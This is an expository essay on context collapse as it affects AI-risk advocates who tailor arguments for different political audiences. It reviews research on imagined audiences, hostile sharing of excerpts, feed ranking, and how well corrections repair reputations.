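# Context collapse and the leaking of audience-specific messages about AI risk

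## What context collapse is and why AI risk messages are tailored

Context collapse is the merging of audiences that a speaker would normally address separately, so that they all receive the same message. Media scholars developed the idea for broadcasting and then for social media. It also applies to people who campaign about the dangers of artificial intelligence, because many of them make different arguments to conservatives than to progressives, legislators or donors. A tailored message is one whose arguments, emphasis or messenger have been chosen for a particular group. Speakers are most comfortable tailoring messages when each group hears only its own version.

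In a hypothetical case, an advocate tells a room of conservative veterans that unsafe AI threatens national security, and a week later tells a union meeting that a handful of companies are gathering too much power. Someone films both talks, and each group sees the clip of the other's. People in both groups start to wonder which speech the advocate meant, though the advocate may well have meant both.

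### Where the idea comes from

The idea of context collapse starts with Goffman's (1956) account of how people keep their audiences apart. *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* treats everyday conduct as a series of performances, and calls it "audience segregation" when a person ensures that the people who see him in one role don't see him in another. Goffman did not regard this as fraud. He quoted William James on the youth who is demure in front of parents and teachers but "swears and swaggers like a pirate" among his friends. He also thought that audiences help maintain the separation, because taking a performer at face value saves everyone time and emotional energy. In the invented case, the union members never asked what the advocate says to veterans, and would probably have found it odd to ask.

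Goffman admitted that his illustrations ranged from respectable research to colourful memoirs, so his book offers a perspective rather than measurements. But he made an observation that matters a good deal for leaks. A sceptical audience seizes on trifling flaws as a sign that the whole performance is false, and even a friendly audience can lose some faith, at least for a moment, over a tiny discrepancy.

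Joshua Meyrowitz argued in his 1985 book *No Sense of Place* that radio and television merged audiences that speakers had been able to address separately. One of his examples was the civil rights leader Stokely Carmichael, who in the 1960s spoke in one style to Black audiences and in another to white ones. When he spoke on the air, he reached both at once. *Social Network Sites as Networked Publics* (boyd, 2010) recounts that there was no neutral style available, and that Carmichael used his Black speaking style and alienated white society. Carmichael knew that broadcasting had merged his audiences and could decide which one to risk losing, but a speaker whose talk is later shared as a clip doesn't get that choice.

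According to danah boyd, social network sites spread Carmichael's problem to ordinary people. Digital material persists by default, anyone can copy it, strangers can find it by searching, and it can reach an enormous audience. But boyd cautions that such an audience isn't guaranteed, and most posts reach very few people. The material that spreads is often funny, crude or embarrassing, and even widely seen material may not cross political divisions. So a tailored message can sit online for years without reaching the people it would annoy, and often somebody has to bring it to their attention.

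Context collapse predates the internet. Weddings and funerals have always brought a person's separate circles together, as Jenny Davis pointed out in a 2013 literature review for The Society Pages, a sociology site. The difference, according to boyd, is that people at a wedding can see who is there. Someone who runs into the boss while out with friends can adjust, and the boss knows what has happened too. Online, the speaker may not learn for weeks that another audience was watching. Davis also writes that audiences give more credence to what other people post about someone than to what that person posts. If that carries over to politics, a clip that an opponent uploads may look like better evidence of an advocate's views than the advocate's own website.

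In 2014 Davis and Jurgenson divided context collapse into two kinds, according to whether the person whose audiences merge intended it. In a context collusion, that person brings the audiences together on purpose, as when someone announces a break-up to family, colleagues and old schoolfriends in a single post. In a context collision, the audiences meet although that person did nothing to cause it and may not even know. A talk meets the wrong audience by collision, from the speaker's point of view, whether an algorithm recommends it to them or an opponent deliberately clips it and posts it where it will do the most harm. *Forced Context Collapse or The Right to Hide in Plain Sight* uses the term "forced context collapse" when a third party imposes the collapse, and applies it to journalists who put people's social media posts into news stories. The difference between accidental and forced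 collisions matters to advocates because caution about settings and venues may reduce the accidents but does much less against somebody who is looking for material.

### The two camps in 2026

"AI risk" can mean anything from biased hiring tools to human extinction. The advocates discussed here warn about catastrophes: AI systems that escape human control, help someone build a weapon of mass killing, or gradually leave people with no say over their own future. The most extreme outcomes are usually called existential risks, or x-risks. The vocabulary itself causes trouble when audiences merge. Gage, in an earlier version of the field guide *The AI Factions*, noted that "safety" means extinction risk to one faction and bias and discrimination to another, so two groups can hear the same sentence as different promises.

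For most of its history, this community had little need to worry about merged audiences because it hardly addressed the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article from the spring of 2026, describes a field that worked in private, among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly. The community now addresses the public too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who did much to shape the case for extinction risk, met with Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026, and Soares has toured with a book and spoken at a street protest. The community also includes protest groups such as PauseAI, research and advocacy bodies such as the Center for AI Safety, and political groups such as Humans First, which employs a "Head of Left Coalition".

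A lot of election money is now involved as well, much of it in super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million by 6 November 2026, including $44.4 million from the side that wants tighter control of the technology.

The best-funded opponent is Leading the Future, a super PAC network that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). According to Gage, the network believes that AI means abundance, that regulation protects incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of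 Andreessen Horowitz, has dismissed efforts to communicate about AI risk as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money", Transformer reports. A clip in which an advocate seems to tell different audiences different things would be obviously useful to people who hold that view.

Two camps is a simplification, and Gage counts six factions. Some of the people most likely to take a leaked message badly do not support the industry. Many leading advocates have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by quantitative reasoning and has enemies in several political groups. Transformer quotes a former Biden official who said that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil". This is one official's impression, but it suggests that advocates can face a hostile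 audience (people disposed to reject the speaker or the cause, who meet the message second-hand) on either side of them politically.

### Why advocates tailor

Support for regulating AI crosses party lines, but the reasons for it are much less widely shared. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June and found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach; 86% of all respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. However, Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals fairly well but conservatives poorly, which gives advocates a reason to use a different messenger with conservatives.

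Republicans and Democrats also differ more than they used to in their views of AI companies. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by May 2026. Democrats are therefore probably more receptive to a speech against corporate power. This is uncertain because the Republican average hides the split between "MAGA Populists" and the "Tech Right", two of Gage's six factions.

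Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reported in October that Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC on the restrictive side, was targeting both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts. A group with targets in both parties has to win over voters who agree about little else. Leading the Future, in the other camp, has the same difficulty and handles it by running one vehicle for Democrats, called Think Big, and another for Republicans, called American Mission.

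Advocates also tailor their messages by choosing which subject to raise, and they disagree about that choice. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that, of the themes it tested, existential risk moved people least and jobs and children moved them most. Alex McCoy of Humans First concludes that large protests will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. McCoy sees these issues as symptoms of a deeper problem, a set of unaccountable investors and executives, which is roughly what x-risk advocates have been fighting from another angle. The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees, and told Transformer that the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and a vague public sympathy for regulation, both of which a badly run popular movement could ruin. Leicht also fears that a campaign about everyone's concerns would lead to laws that leave out extinction.

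McCoy seems to have the stronger argument on turnout, but Leicht's worry is still hard to dismiss because it is partly about honesty. If a campaign talks about children because the subject polls well, its supporters may think it has a different purpose than its organisers do.

### Emphasis, contradiction and concealment

Critics and defenders of tailoring often have different practices in mind. An advocate can change the emphasis for each audience, tell one audience something that contradicts what they told another, or conceal a belief from everyone outside a trusted circle. These practices look alike in a headline about what somebody "really" told donors, but a leak reveals something different in each case.

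The advocate in the invented case changed emphasis. National security and corporate power are both reasons to want AI under control, a person can sincerely hold both, and nothing said to the veterans would be false at the union hall. Some critics, boyd reports, think that keeping contexts apart only encourages deception. In reply, boyd says that bilingual people choose a language to suit the company, and that anyone explaining a subject adjusts to what the listeners already know. When a change of emphasis leaks, the new audience learns that the speaker had other audiences and thought about how to please them, which can hurt even when nobody has lied. Goffman quotes an American etiquette guide of 1839 on a guest who is delighted to hear that his host is glad to see him, until he hears the host say it to twenty other people and feels "some resentment at having been imposed on". A good reply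 for the advocate is to repeat both arguments to both groups.

That reply fails when the messages contradict each other. Suppose the advocate had told the veterans that America must build the most powerful AI before China does, and had told the union that nobody should build it. The two demands cannot both be met, so a leak would show that the advocate told at least one audience something they did not intend to act on. Explaining the context would not resolve the contradiction, and the comparison with boyd's bilingual friend would not apply, because a translation has to preserve the meaning. The only decent defence would be that the advocate changed their mind between the two speeches, which the dates would have to support.

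Concealment is harder to spot because every public statement may be true and consistent with the rest. An advocate might campaign for a child-safety bill and believe in it, while privately seeing it as the first step towards a worldwide halt to AI development that the bill's supporters have never heard of. If that motive leaks, it changes how people interpret everything the advocate said before, including the true parts. A workable test for concealment is whether the audience would think differently about the request if it knew about the missing belief. By that test, an advocate who leaves extinction out of a ten-minute talk on data centres is usually just being brief, but is hiding something if the reason for the omission is that listeners would otherwise refuse the request.

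Some real cases fall near the border between tailoring a message and concealing its purpose. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit called GuardRail Now, told Transformer that x-risk was his primary concern and added, "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination." He was openly describing his strategy and its goal to a journalist, on the record, which is nearly the opposite of concealment, but out of context the quote could pass for a confession. Gage's earlier guide is similarly frank that, for the populist faction, surveillance, deepfakes and job losses are both legitimate concerns and "organizing gateways" to demands about power and wealth. A hostile reader could quote the phrase about gateways and leave out that the concerns are legitimate.

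Audiences can also suspect concealment before any message leaks. In a survey of 17 AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, the researcher Richard Ngo criticised its reliance on fundraising and back-room deals, and said an outside observer would find it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations". An audience that is already suspicious is likely to mistake a change of emphasis for concealment.

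### What kind of evidence exists

No controlled study of leaked AI risk messages appears to exist, though one would not be hard to design. Researchers could show conservatives an advocate's pitch to progressives, tell a randomly chosen half who the intended audience was, and compare how much each half trusted the advocate and supported the policy. Without such a study, any estimate of the damage from leaks has to rely on related research.

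Interviews with Twitter users and similar studies show how people picture their audiences and misjudge them, but provide little evidence about what unexpected audiences do next. Experiments on selective quotation and overheard remarks can establish cause and effect, though mostly on other subjects and with strangers reading a screen. Leaked remarks from election campaigns involve real stakes and real opponents, but researchers can't observe how the same election would have gone had the remark stayed private. The evidence on AI is mostly case reports, which can document who said what, who passed it on and how an organisation responded. These reports are enough to prove that messages can leak from a friendly audience to an unfriendly one, but they can't show what share of tailored messages leak, because the ones that don't leak go unreported.

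## Studies of unseen audiences and of how excerpts travel

People who post online usually cannot see who is reading, so they write for the readers they picture. Media scholars call these readers the "imagined audience", which may differ from the people who actually see the message. Anyone who tailors a message assumes that the two groups are roughly the same. Most research on this assumption concerns ordinary people posting to friends and followers, and research on how political material spreads mostly concerns politicians and news outlets. Both kinds of research apply to advocates only by analogy, although the analogy is fairly close in places.

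### Whom people picture when they post

For *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, Marwick and boyd (2010) used Twitter to ask its users questions such as "Who do you imagine reading your tweets?" They asked their own followers, people whose posts appeared in the site's public timeline, the individuals among the 300 most-followed accounts, and some users with between 1,000 and 15,000 followers. They received 226 replies from 181 people. They sought varied answers rather than a representative sample, so the study can show that some users think in a certain way but not how many do.

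Many respondents said they wrote for friends, and those with large followings often said fans. Some said they wrote for themselves, and a few objected to the idea of having an audience. Others had an ideal reader, whom one described as "a fellow nerd". Marwick and boyd remark that the ideal reader is often a mirror image of the writer. This is a problem for advocates, because a writer who pictures a sympathetic reader is likely to leave unexplained the things an unsympathetic reader would criticize.

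Respondents also had unwelcome readers in mind. Marwick and boyd use the term "nightmare reader" for the most sensitive people who might be looking, such as parents, partners and bosses. Respondents usually censored themselves to guard against these readers, avoiding posts about relationships, complaints about work, and often religion and politics. One had become careful after a tweet led to threats of a lawsuit and of losing work. But respondents knew all these readers and could predict their objections. Somebody who searches an advocate's old talks for something damaging is usually a stranger, and the advocate will find it much harder to guess what a stranger will find useful.

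Some users mixed their material rather than fall silent. Soraya Darabi, then the social media strategist for the *New York Times*, had 472,000 followers and used software to track their interests. Darabi posted mainly about media and marketing, added some music, and asked close friends whether the result sounded too much like a marketer. Brooks Bayne, with 95,000 followers, used hashtags to direct posts to separate "silos" that included politics, technology and bacon. Both tailored their messages publicly, so followers interested in one topic could also see posts on the others, and nobody could later expose those posts as hidden.

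Coded language is another way to speak to two audiences at once. Marwick and boyd cite earlier research on George W. Bush, who included references to hymns and Bible verses in his speeches. Evangelical listeners would recognise these references, which would not put off anyone else. Coded language can still work when the audiences merge, as long as nobody explains the code to the people who missed it.

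When Marwick and boyd asked what made someone seem authentic, respondents contrasted authenticity with strategic self-promotion. Some thought managing an audience was phony in itself. One was more forgiving: "Promo is fine. Lying isn't." The respondents were self-selected users of a website that was then new, so their views are weak evidence about voters or legislators. Still, they suggest that at least some people will dislike finding out that a message was tailored, even if everything in it was true.

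### Guessing the size of the audience

Social media users also misjudge how many people see their posts. In *Quantifying the Invisible Audience in Social Networks*, Bernstein, Bakshy and colleagues (2013) used Facebook's logs for about 220,000 American users who shared their posts with friends only. They counted a friend as part of the audience if a post stayed on that friend's screen for at least 0.9 seconds. They then showed 589 of these users one of their recent posts and asked how many people had seen it.

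The median guess was 20 friends, and the median true audience was 78. When Bernstein and colleagues compared each person's guess with that person's true audience, the median guess was 27% of the real number. They also asked a separate group of 542 users to estimate their audience "in general", and compared the answers with the number of friends who had seen any of their posts that month. This group did slightly better, with a median guess of about a third of the true figure.

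The guesses were also nearly useless for telling large audiences from small ones, since they accounted for only about 4% of the variation in true audience size. Nearly a quarter of respondents said they had simply guessed. Others worked from likes and comments or took a fraction of their friend count, but these methods were no more accurate than guessing. This may be because the number of likes and comments in the logs varied widely between posts and was a poor sign of how many people had seen one. An advocate whose post gets three likes therefore can't conclude that only a few people saw it.

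The 27% figure should not be applied to leaks, because Bernstein and colleagues measured how many friends saw friends-only posts in June 2012 and deliberately did not examine who those friends were. Their data include no strangers, let alone opponents. The respondents also had little reason to worry about being seen. Only 3% wanted a smaller audience than they thought they had, and nearly half wanted a larger one.

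### Costa's objection

Marwick and boyd treated merged audiences as an effect of social media. Costa, in *Social Media as Practices*, argues that whether audiences merge depends on how people use the platforms. Costa spent 15 months in 2013 and 2014 among people aged 15 to 35 in Mardin, a town in the Kurdish region of southeast Turkey, and conducted more than 100 in-depth interviews. People there commonly had two, three or four Facebook accounts, or divided one account into closed groups. One young man could hardly believe that people in Milan and London tended to have a single account. A 35-year-old shopkeeper had twelve, including separate ones for relatives, for work friends and for women he did not want his wife to know about. An unmarried 21-year-old woman used an invented name and a picture of a baby so that her parents would not learn that she was online at all.

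Even on the public part of Facebook, these users mostly knew who would be looking. They expected relatives, neighbours and family friends, and they posted formal portraits in which they dressed and posed as they would at a wedding. Costa concludes that contexts do not collapse on social media in Mardin, and that scholars had mistaken the habits of British and American users for a property of the technology.

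Pagh (2020) also holds that context collapse is not built into platforms, and describes people who work to minimize it. By contrast, Sarmiento et al. (2024) found particularly strong effects of collapse in ethnographic research with teenagers, and they argue that these effects have become more pronounced as the technology has developed. They add a "distortion of time" to the merging of audiences. The two studies may not conflict, since teenagers in one place can struggle with something that adults in another have learned to prevent.

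Costa's evidence refutes the claim that social media make context collapse inevitable, but it is less reassuring about deliberate exposure. The strongest social fear people in Mardin had about Facebook was that somebody would use stolen photographs to dishonour them and their families. Their privacy settings could not protect them from someone who already had access.

Public advocates also can't copy the methods that worked best in Mardin. An invented name doesn't help someone whose reputation is part of the argument, and secret accounts for different political groups would, if exposed, make a worse news story than most leaked talks. Costa's findings are mainly about Facebook, because few people in Mardin used Twitter. According to Marwick and boyd, the vast majority of Twitter accounts were public.

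### From a recording to an excerpt

Recirculation is the reposting of all or part of a message to an audience it was not made for. The invented advocate spoke to a union about corporate power and to conservative veterans about national security. Before the union talk can annoy the veterans, someone has to record it and someone has to choose an excerpt. An opponent then adds a caption explaining why veterans should object and posts the excerpt where they or their friends will see it. The platform's ranking system largely determines how many of them do. Each study below measures one part of this process, mostly using material other than excerpts.

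A message is easy to record, whether in a phone video, a podcast, a slide or an email. Marwick and boyd note that an email has named recipients while a tweet is visible to anyone who looks, but also that people paste tweets into emails and copy them to other sites. A guest list or privacy setting limits who can make the first copy but doesn't control what happens to that copy afterwards.

An excerpt can change a message even when every word is accurate. According to Marwick and boyd, people who passed tweets on often altered them, and the original author's name could disappear. A two-hour podcast gives an opponent much more to choose from, and a clip can leave out the question the speaker was answering. The worst form of this is contextomy, quoting words so selectively that their meaning changes. An opponent could probably use the union talk against the speaker without going that far, by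 playing thirty honest seconds about greedy companies to people who had heard only about national security.

Researchers have trouble counting such excerpts. When someone quotes a tweet with Twitter's quote button, the platform stores a link to the original, so a researcher can match the two. Screenshots have no such link, and neither do clips that people cut from podcasts and upload themselves, or response videos, in which a critic plays parts of a recording and comments on them. In a dataset of shares, each of these appears as a new post by whoever uploaded it. Counts of quote posts are therefore the best available measure of hostile captions, but they miss the forms in which a talk or podcast is most likely to spread.

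### Adding a hostile caption

Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter*, began with a random sample of about 1.4 million Twitter users. They tracked how these users shared posts by politicians, pundits and news organisations from 2016 to 2019, and estimated each user's politics from the accounts they followed. They labelled some of the comments that users added to these posts as positive, neutral or negative by hand, then trained a model to classify the rest.

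Of 20.7 million shares, about 93% were of posts from the user's own side. People were much more likely to add a comment when they shared an opponent's post. Liberals commented on 37% of the conservative posts they shared and conservatives on 33% of the liberal ones, while both commented on fewer than one in ten of the posts they shared from their own side. Of the comments on opponents' posts, 63% were negative.

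Liberals shared about 1.1 million posts from the other side and added a negative comment to 24% of them. Conservatives shared about 0.4 million and added one to 21%. That works out to around 350,000 negative quote posts in four years, or less than 2% of all the shares in the study. More than three-quarters of cross-party shares had no negative comment, although some of the bare retweets may also have been meant as mockery.

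Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*, found much the same in a far larger dataset of about 543 million retweets and quote tweets about the 2020 US presidential election. Quote tweets made up 6.83% of the total, or about 37 million, and openly hostile ones were only a very small share. Hostile quoting is thus a rare way to share a political post, but even a small fraction of 37 million quote tweets is a large number of hostile captions.

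The two studies differ on which side engages more with the other's material. Wojcieszak and colleagues found that conservatives shared 20 posts from their own side for each one from the other, compared with 10 for liberals. Li and colleagues found that right-leaning users engaged more with material from the other side than left-leaning users did. The studies cover different years and measure political leaning differently, so advocates should not assume that hostile attention will come mainly from one side.

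### Words about the other side

The wording of a post also seems to affect how far it spreads. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. In each post they counted the politicians' names and labels, such as "leftist" or "far-right", that referred to the other political side, or out-group. They then estimated how the number of shares changed with each extra out-group word, adjusting for factors such as the account's following and whether the post had a link or picture.

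On average, each additional word about the other side was associated with 67% more shares. The figure was 41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress. Words about a poster's own side had no significant association with shares, and each negative emotional word was associated with only about 14% more. Because the model uses the logarithm of the number of shares, the effects multiply, so a post with two words about the other side would be expected to get about 2.8 times (1.67 × 1.67) as many shares as a similar post with none.

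When an opponent shares a clip of a talk, the words they write above it probably matter most. Rathje and colleagues used word lists that covered politicians and party labels, so "AI safety researcher" would not have counted. General labels had the strongest association with sharing, at 91% per word, compared with 82% for the most famous politicians and 43% for members of Congress in general. If this carries over to arguments about AI, an opponent addressing conservatives would gain more by calling the advocate a leftist than by calling them a doomer. This extrapolation gives advocates a practical reason to avoid becoming attached to one party.

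Rathje and colleagues acknowledge that their study is correlational. Politicians may mention their opponents most when the news is already dramatic, in which case the news could explain some of the sharing. Most of the posts date from 2016 to 2020, a period of unusually bitter politics. But *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a review of research on how platforms order their feeds, reports an analysis of US senators' tweets from 2022 in which words about the out-group were again among the strongest correlates of sharing.

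Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, tested cause and effect using 43,932 headlines that the website Upworthy had tried out on its readers in randomised trials. Negative language about an out-group raised engagement by 14.1%, while negative language about the reader's own group raised it by 1.6%. The 14.1% increase is much smaller than 67%, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because clicking on a headline is private and sharing a post is public.

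Other results give less support to the idea that hostility spreads. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covers more than 150,000 randomised headline tests on 398 news platforms and reports no average effect of negative language, but large differences between platforms. It concerns negativity in general, so it doesn't contradict Rasmussen and colleagues outright, but it does suggest that generalising from Upworthy alone is risky. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) found that in eight of nine countries, tweets that mentioned a user from the other side got significantly less engagement than tweets that mentioned one from the same side. However, mentioning a user is often a way of talking to them, whereas Rathje and colleagues mostly counted talk about opponents.

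*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found that people reshared 0.662% of posts that expressed partisan animosity, slightly less than the 0.674% for other political posts. This seems to conflict with the finding of Rathje and colleagues, but they counted total shares, which depend both on how many people see a post and on how readily each of them passes it on. The two findings are compatible if platforms show divisive posts to more people, which would raise the totals even if individual readers were no keener to share them. In that case, ranking would explain more of the difference than readers' preferences.

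The closest evidence on short clips comes from video. *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that videos appealing to disgust got 98.4% more shares than comparable videos, and that stressing divisions between groups attracted more engagement than appealing to belonging. But on Facebook, *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found that negative news posts in six countries got less engagement than other news posts. A captioned clip of an AI advocate is more like a political TikTok than an ordinary news post, so the German finding is probably the better guide, even though it comes from a single election.

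### Reaching a new network

Cross-party sharing is rare, but figures on it understate how far a hostile excerpt can spread, because the excerpt has to cross only once. When a conservative commentator posts the union talk, the followers who pass it on are sharing a conservative's post. Wojcieszak and colleagues would count these as shares within one side, which outnumbered cross-party shares by 13 to 1. Roughly 90% of the political accounts that politically active users followed were on their own side, so after the first hostile post the clip can spread through accounts people already follow.

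The network that a clip enters may be quite small, however. About 60% of the users in Wojcieszak and colleagues' sample followed none of the 2,624 politicians, pundits and news outlets on the list. The researchers could estimate the politics of only 13% of the sample, and this politically engaged minority made 86% of all the shares of those accounts' posts. A clip could therefore spread widely among people who argue about politics online and remain unknown to almost everyone else. That would be a problem for a campaign aimed at activists but might hardly affect one aimed at the general public.

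Tulane University's *Rage clicks* describes a study in which researchers showed political posts to more than 500,000 Americans on Facebook. Users were far more likely to react to or comment on posts that contradicted their beliefs, especially when they felt their core values were being challenged. This could help explain why a message made for a friendly group gets such a strong response elsewhere, and it should make advocates wary of judging how many people object by the number of comments.

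Disagreement in a post's comments seems to attract more attention to the post. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) reports a field experiment in which Facebook ads with opposing comments drew more interactions and link clicks than ads with supportive ones. Having any comments at all raised the share of people who clicked to expand the post by about a fifth, from 0.25% to about 0.30%. The effect of the comment section was largest in conservative areas. If people respond to captioned clips as they do to ads, supporters who defend an advocate in the comments under a hostile clip may help more people find it.

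### Ranking

Most platforms rank posts by more than how recent they are. Bernstein and colleagues described Facebook's feed as ordered partly by how likely the viewer was to interact with each post. Rathje and colleagues add that the company later announced a change to favour "deeper" forms of engagement, such as comments and reactions. In their data, words about the other side were strongly associated with those responses, and each such word was associated with about twice as many "angry" reactions. A ranking system that favours posts with more comments will tend to promote the union clip whether veterans are praising it or demanding an apology.

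*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* quotes an internal Facebook analysis from 2020 that surveyed people on whether posts were good or bad for the world. Among posts with the greatest reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, "bad for the world" answers were more common than average and "good for the world" answers less common. Rathje and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Facebook tested a way of demoting the "bad" posts, saw engagement fall, and decided against it.

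This evidence is suggestive, but it does not establish how much ranking adds to a given clip's spread. Rathje and colleagues could not separate the platforms' influence from that of their users, because the companies disclose little about how their systems work. In the reranking experiment, participants shown more partisan animosity reposted at a rate of 1.07%, compared with 0.52% in the control group, but the figures were so noisy that the difference could easily be chance. Nearly all of these findings also predate the current ranking systems, and platforms can change them without telling anyone.

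### Excerpts that nobody shared

Li and colleagues' half a billion records include only posts that somebody passed on. A hostile clip that an opponent uploaded and nobody shared would be missing, as would any excerpt that an opponent decided was too dull to post. These omissions matter for estimating risk. Suppose that ten clips of AI advocates spread widely in one year. If opponents posted twenty, an advocate who gets clipped has an even chance of serious exposure. If they posted 20,000, the chance is one in 2,000. Someone who sees only the ten clips that spread can't tell which estimate is right.

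Platforms could narrow this down, because they record views as well as shares. Bernstein and colleagues could count silent readers because they had access to Facebook's logs. Rathje and colleagues used the data that Facebook and Twitter made available to outsiders, which did not even show who had shared the posts they studied.

View counts still wouldn't show whether anyone had changed their mind. An angry comment under the union clip might come from a veteran who had trusted the advocate the day before, or from one who had always thought AI risk was a left-wing cause. The advocate has lost a veteran's trust only in the first case, but the two comments could be identical. To tell them apart, researchers would have to know what each veteran thought beforehand, or run an experiment.

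## Experiments on excerpts, overheard remarks and corrections

Experiments can distinguish a veteran who changed their mind from one who was hostile all along. If researchers randomly assign people to see a clip with a hostile caption or a fair one, the two groups start with much the same opinions, so a clear difference afterwards very probably comes from the caption. The relevant experiments are about politicians, smoking, foreign policy and a man who may have kicked his dog, and the participants usually had no stake in the answer. They still give some idea of how much harm an excerpt does and how much of it a speaker can undo.

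### Restoring the context

The communication scholar Matthew McGlone argued in 2005 that contextomy can do harm that continues even after the context is restored. People who read a distorted quotation form an impression of the speaker, which can affect how they read the full passage later. Suppose the advocate told the union, "Some people say these companies are the enemy, and I don't agree," and an opponent posted only "these companies are the enemy". A veteran who saw the clip first might later hear the whole sentence as a half-hearted denial.

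Later experiments have measured how much of a bad first impression a correction removes, mostly with false accusations rather than trimmed quotations. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, showed Americans short biographies of fictional candidates and then two mock social media posts about each. For some candidates, the first post contained an accusation of misconduct and the second refuted it. For others, the accusation was not refuted, and for the rest, both posts were harmless. Every participant saw candidates of all three kinds and rated how warmly they felt about each.

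Even after the second post cleared them, accused candidates scored lower than candidates nobody had accused. Immediately after reading, the gap was 0.56 standard deviations in the first experiment, with 437 participants, and 0.50 in the second, with 517. A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary, and researchers usually call a gap of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Within half an hour the gap had fallen to 0.27 in both experiments, and in the second it was still 0.27 two days later. When participants had to choose between two candidates, they also tended to vote against the one who had been falsely accused.

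Forgetting doesn't seem to explain this gap, because it remained when Cohen and colleagues looked only at cases in which the participant correctly remembered both posts. Political orientation made no difference to the gap, although younger people, people who relied on intuition and people who knew less about digital media were more affected.

*Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker and less consistent effect. In each of three experiments, about 300 Americans read 27 statements about a man called John. One statement described a bad act: John had an affair with his best friend's wife in the first experiment, kicked his dog in the head in the second, and cut down his neighbours' chestnut tree in the third. Some participants later read a retraction, others did not, and a control group read a neutral statement in place of the bad one. Everyone then rated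 how likable John was.

Without a retraction, each of these acts made John much less likable. Retracting the claim about the chestnut tree completely undid the damage to his likability. About a fifth of the damage remained after the claims about the dog and the affair were retracted, though the remainder for the affair could have been due to chance. When Mickelberg and colleagues pooled the three experiments, they found no reliable lasting effect, but they couldn't rule out a modest one.

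One explanation for the mixed results is that a retracted claim lingers when it fits what people already believe. Mickelberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Thorson in which a false story linked fictional politicians to donations from a convicted felon. After a correction, the politicians' ratings stayed lower only among participants from the opposite party. In an experiment by Ecker and Rodricks, by contrast, participants fully revised their opinion of a student called John once they learned that he hadn't slapped his girlfriend. Cohen and colleagues' posts had few partisan cues, so party loyalty can't be the full explanation, but many people may readily believe that any politician has behaved badly, while having no particular expectations of John.

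If this explanation is right, a correction to the union clip would work best on veterans who had no opinion of AI campaigners and worst on those who already suspected that AI risk was a left-wing cause. An opponent's account probably reaches the suspicious veterans first.

Excerpts are also harder to correct than accusations because they tend to mislead by implication. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* describes an experiment in which some people read explicitly that a son was a suspect, while others read only hints of his guilt. A correction helped both groups, but it helped less when the accusation had been implied. A second experiment with a stronger correction had the same result. Perhaps people are reluctant to give up a conclusion they reached themselves.

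A more basic difference between these experiments and most leaks is that every correction in the experiments could state that something had not happened. The advocate really did tell the union that a handful of companies are gathering too much power, and believes it. The advocate therefore has nothing to retract and can at most add that national security matters too. If the veterans are bothered that the speaker adapts to each audience, they have understood the situation correctly. The research on corrections is therefore a reasonable guide to contextomy, but it probably overstates how well corrections work against accurate excerpts.

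Fact-checking by journalists helps when the material is false. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos suggesting a scandal did substantial damage to reputations, and fact checks reduced that damage. But a denial can also work when the material is true. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found that politicians may succeed in discrediting a genuine recording by calling it fake. An advocate who tried this would be lying, when the leak had shown only a difference in emphasis, and a second recording from the same event could expose the lie.

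### Remarks that were meant for someone else

In 1962 Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger published an experiment on whether speech is more persuasive when listeners seem to overhear it by accident. They took groups of Stanford students on a tour of a psychology laboratory and invited them to try "blind listening" on graduate students talking in a lounge. Half of the groups believed the graduate students knew they had listeners, and half believed they didn't. Everyone actually heard a six-minute tape arguing that smoking does not cause lung cancer.

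A week later, during an ordinary class, a second experimenter handed out a health questionnaire, supposedly from the National Institutes of Health, with four questions about smoking and cancer. The students who thought they had been eavesdropping had moved further towards the view on the tape. The delay and the apparently unrelated survey make it less likely that they were just trying to please the experimenters. According to Macmillan's social psychology textbook, these students were presumably more persuaded because they had no reason to think the speakers were tailoring their words to listeners.

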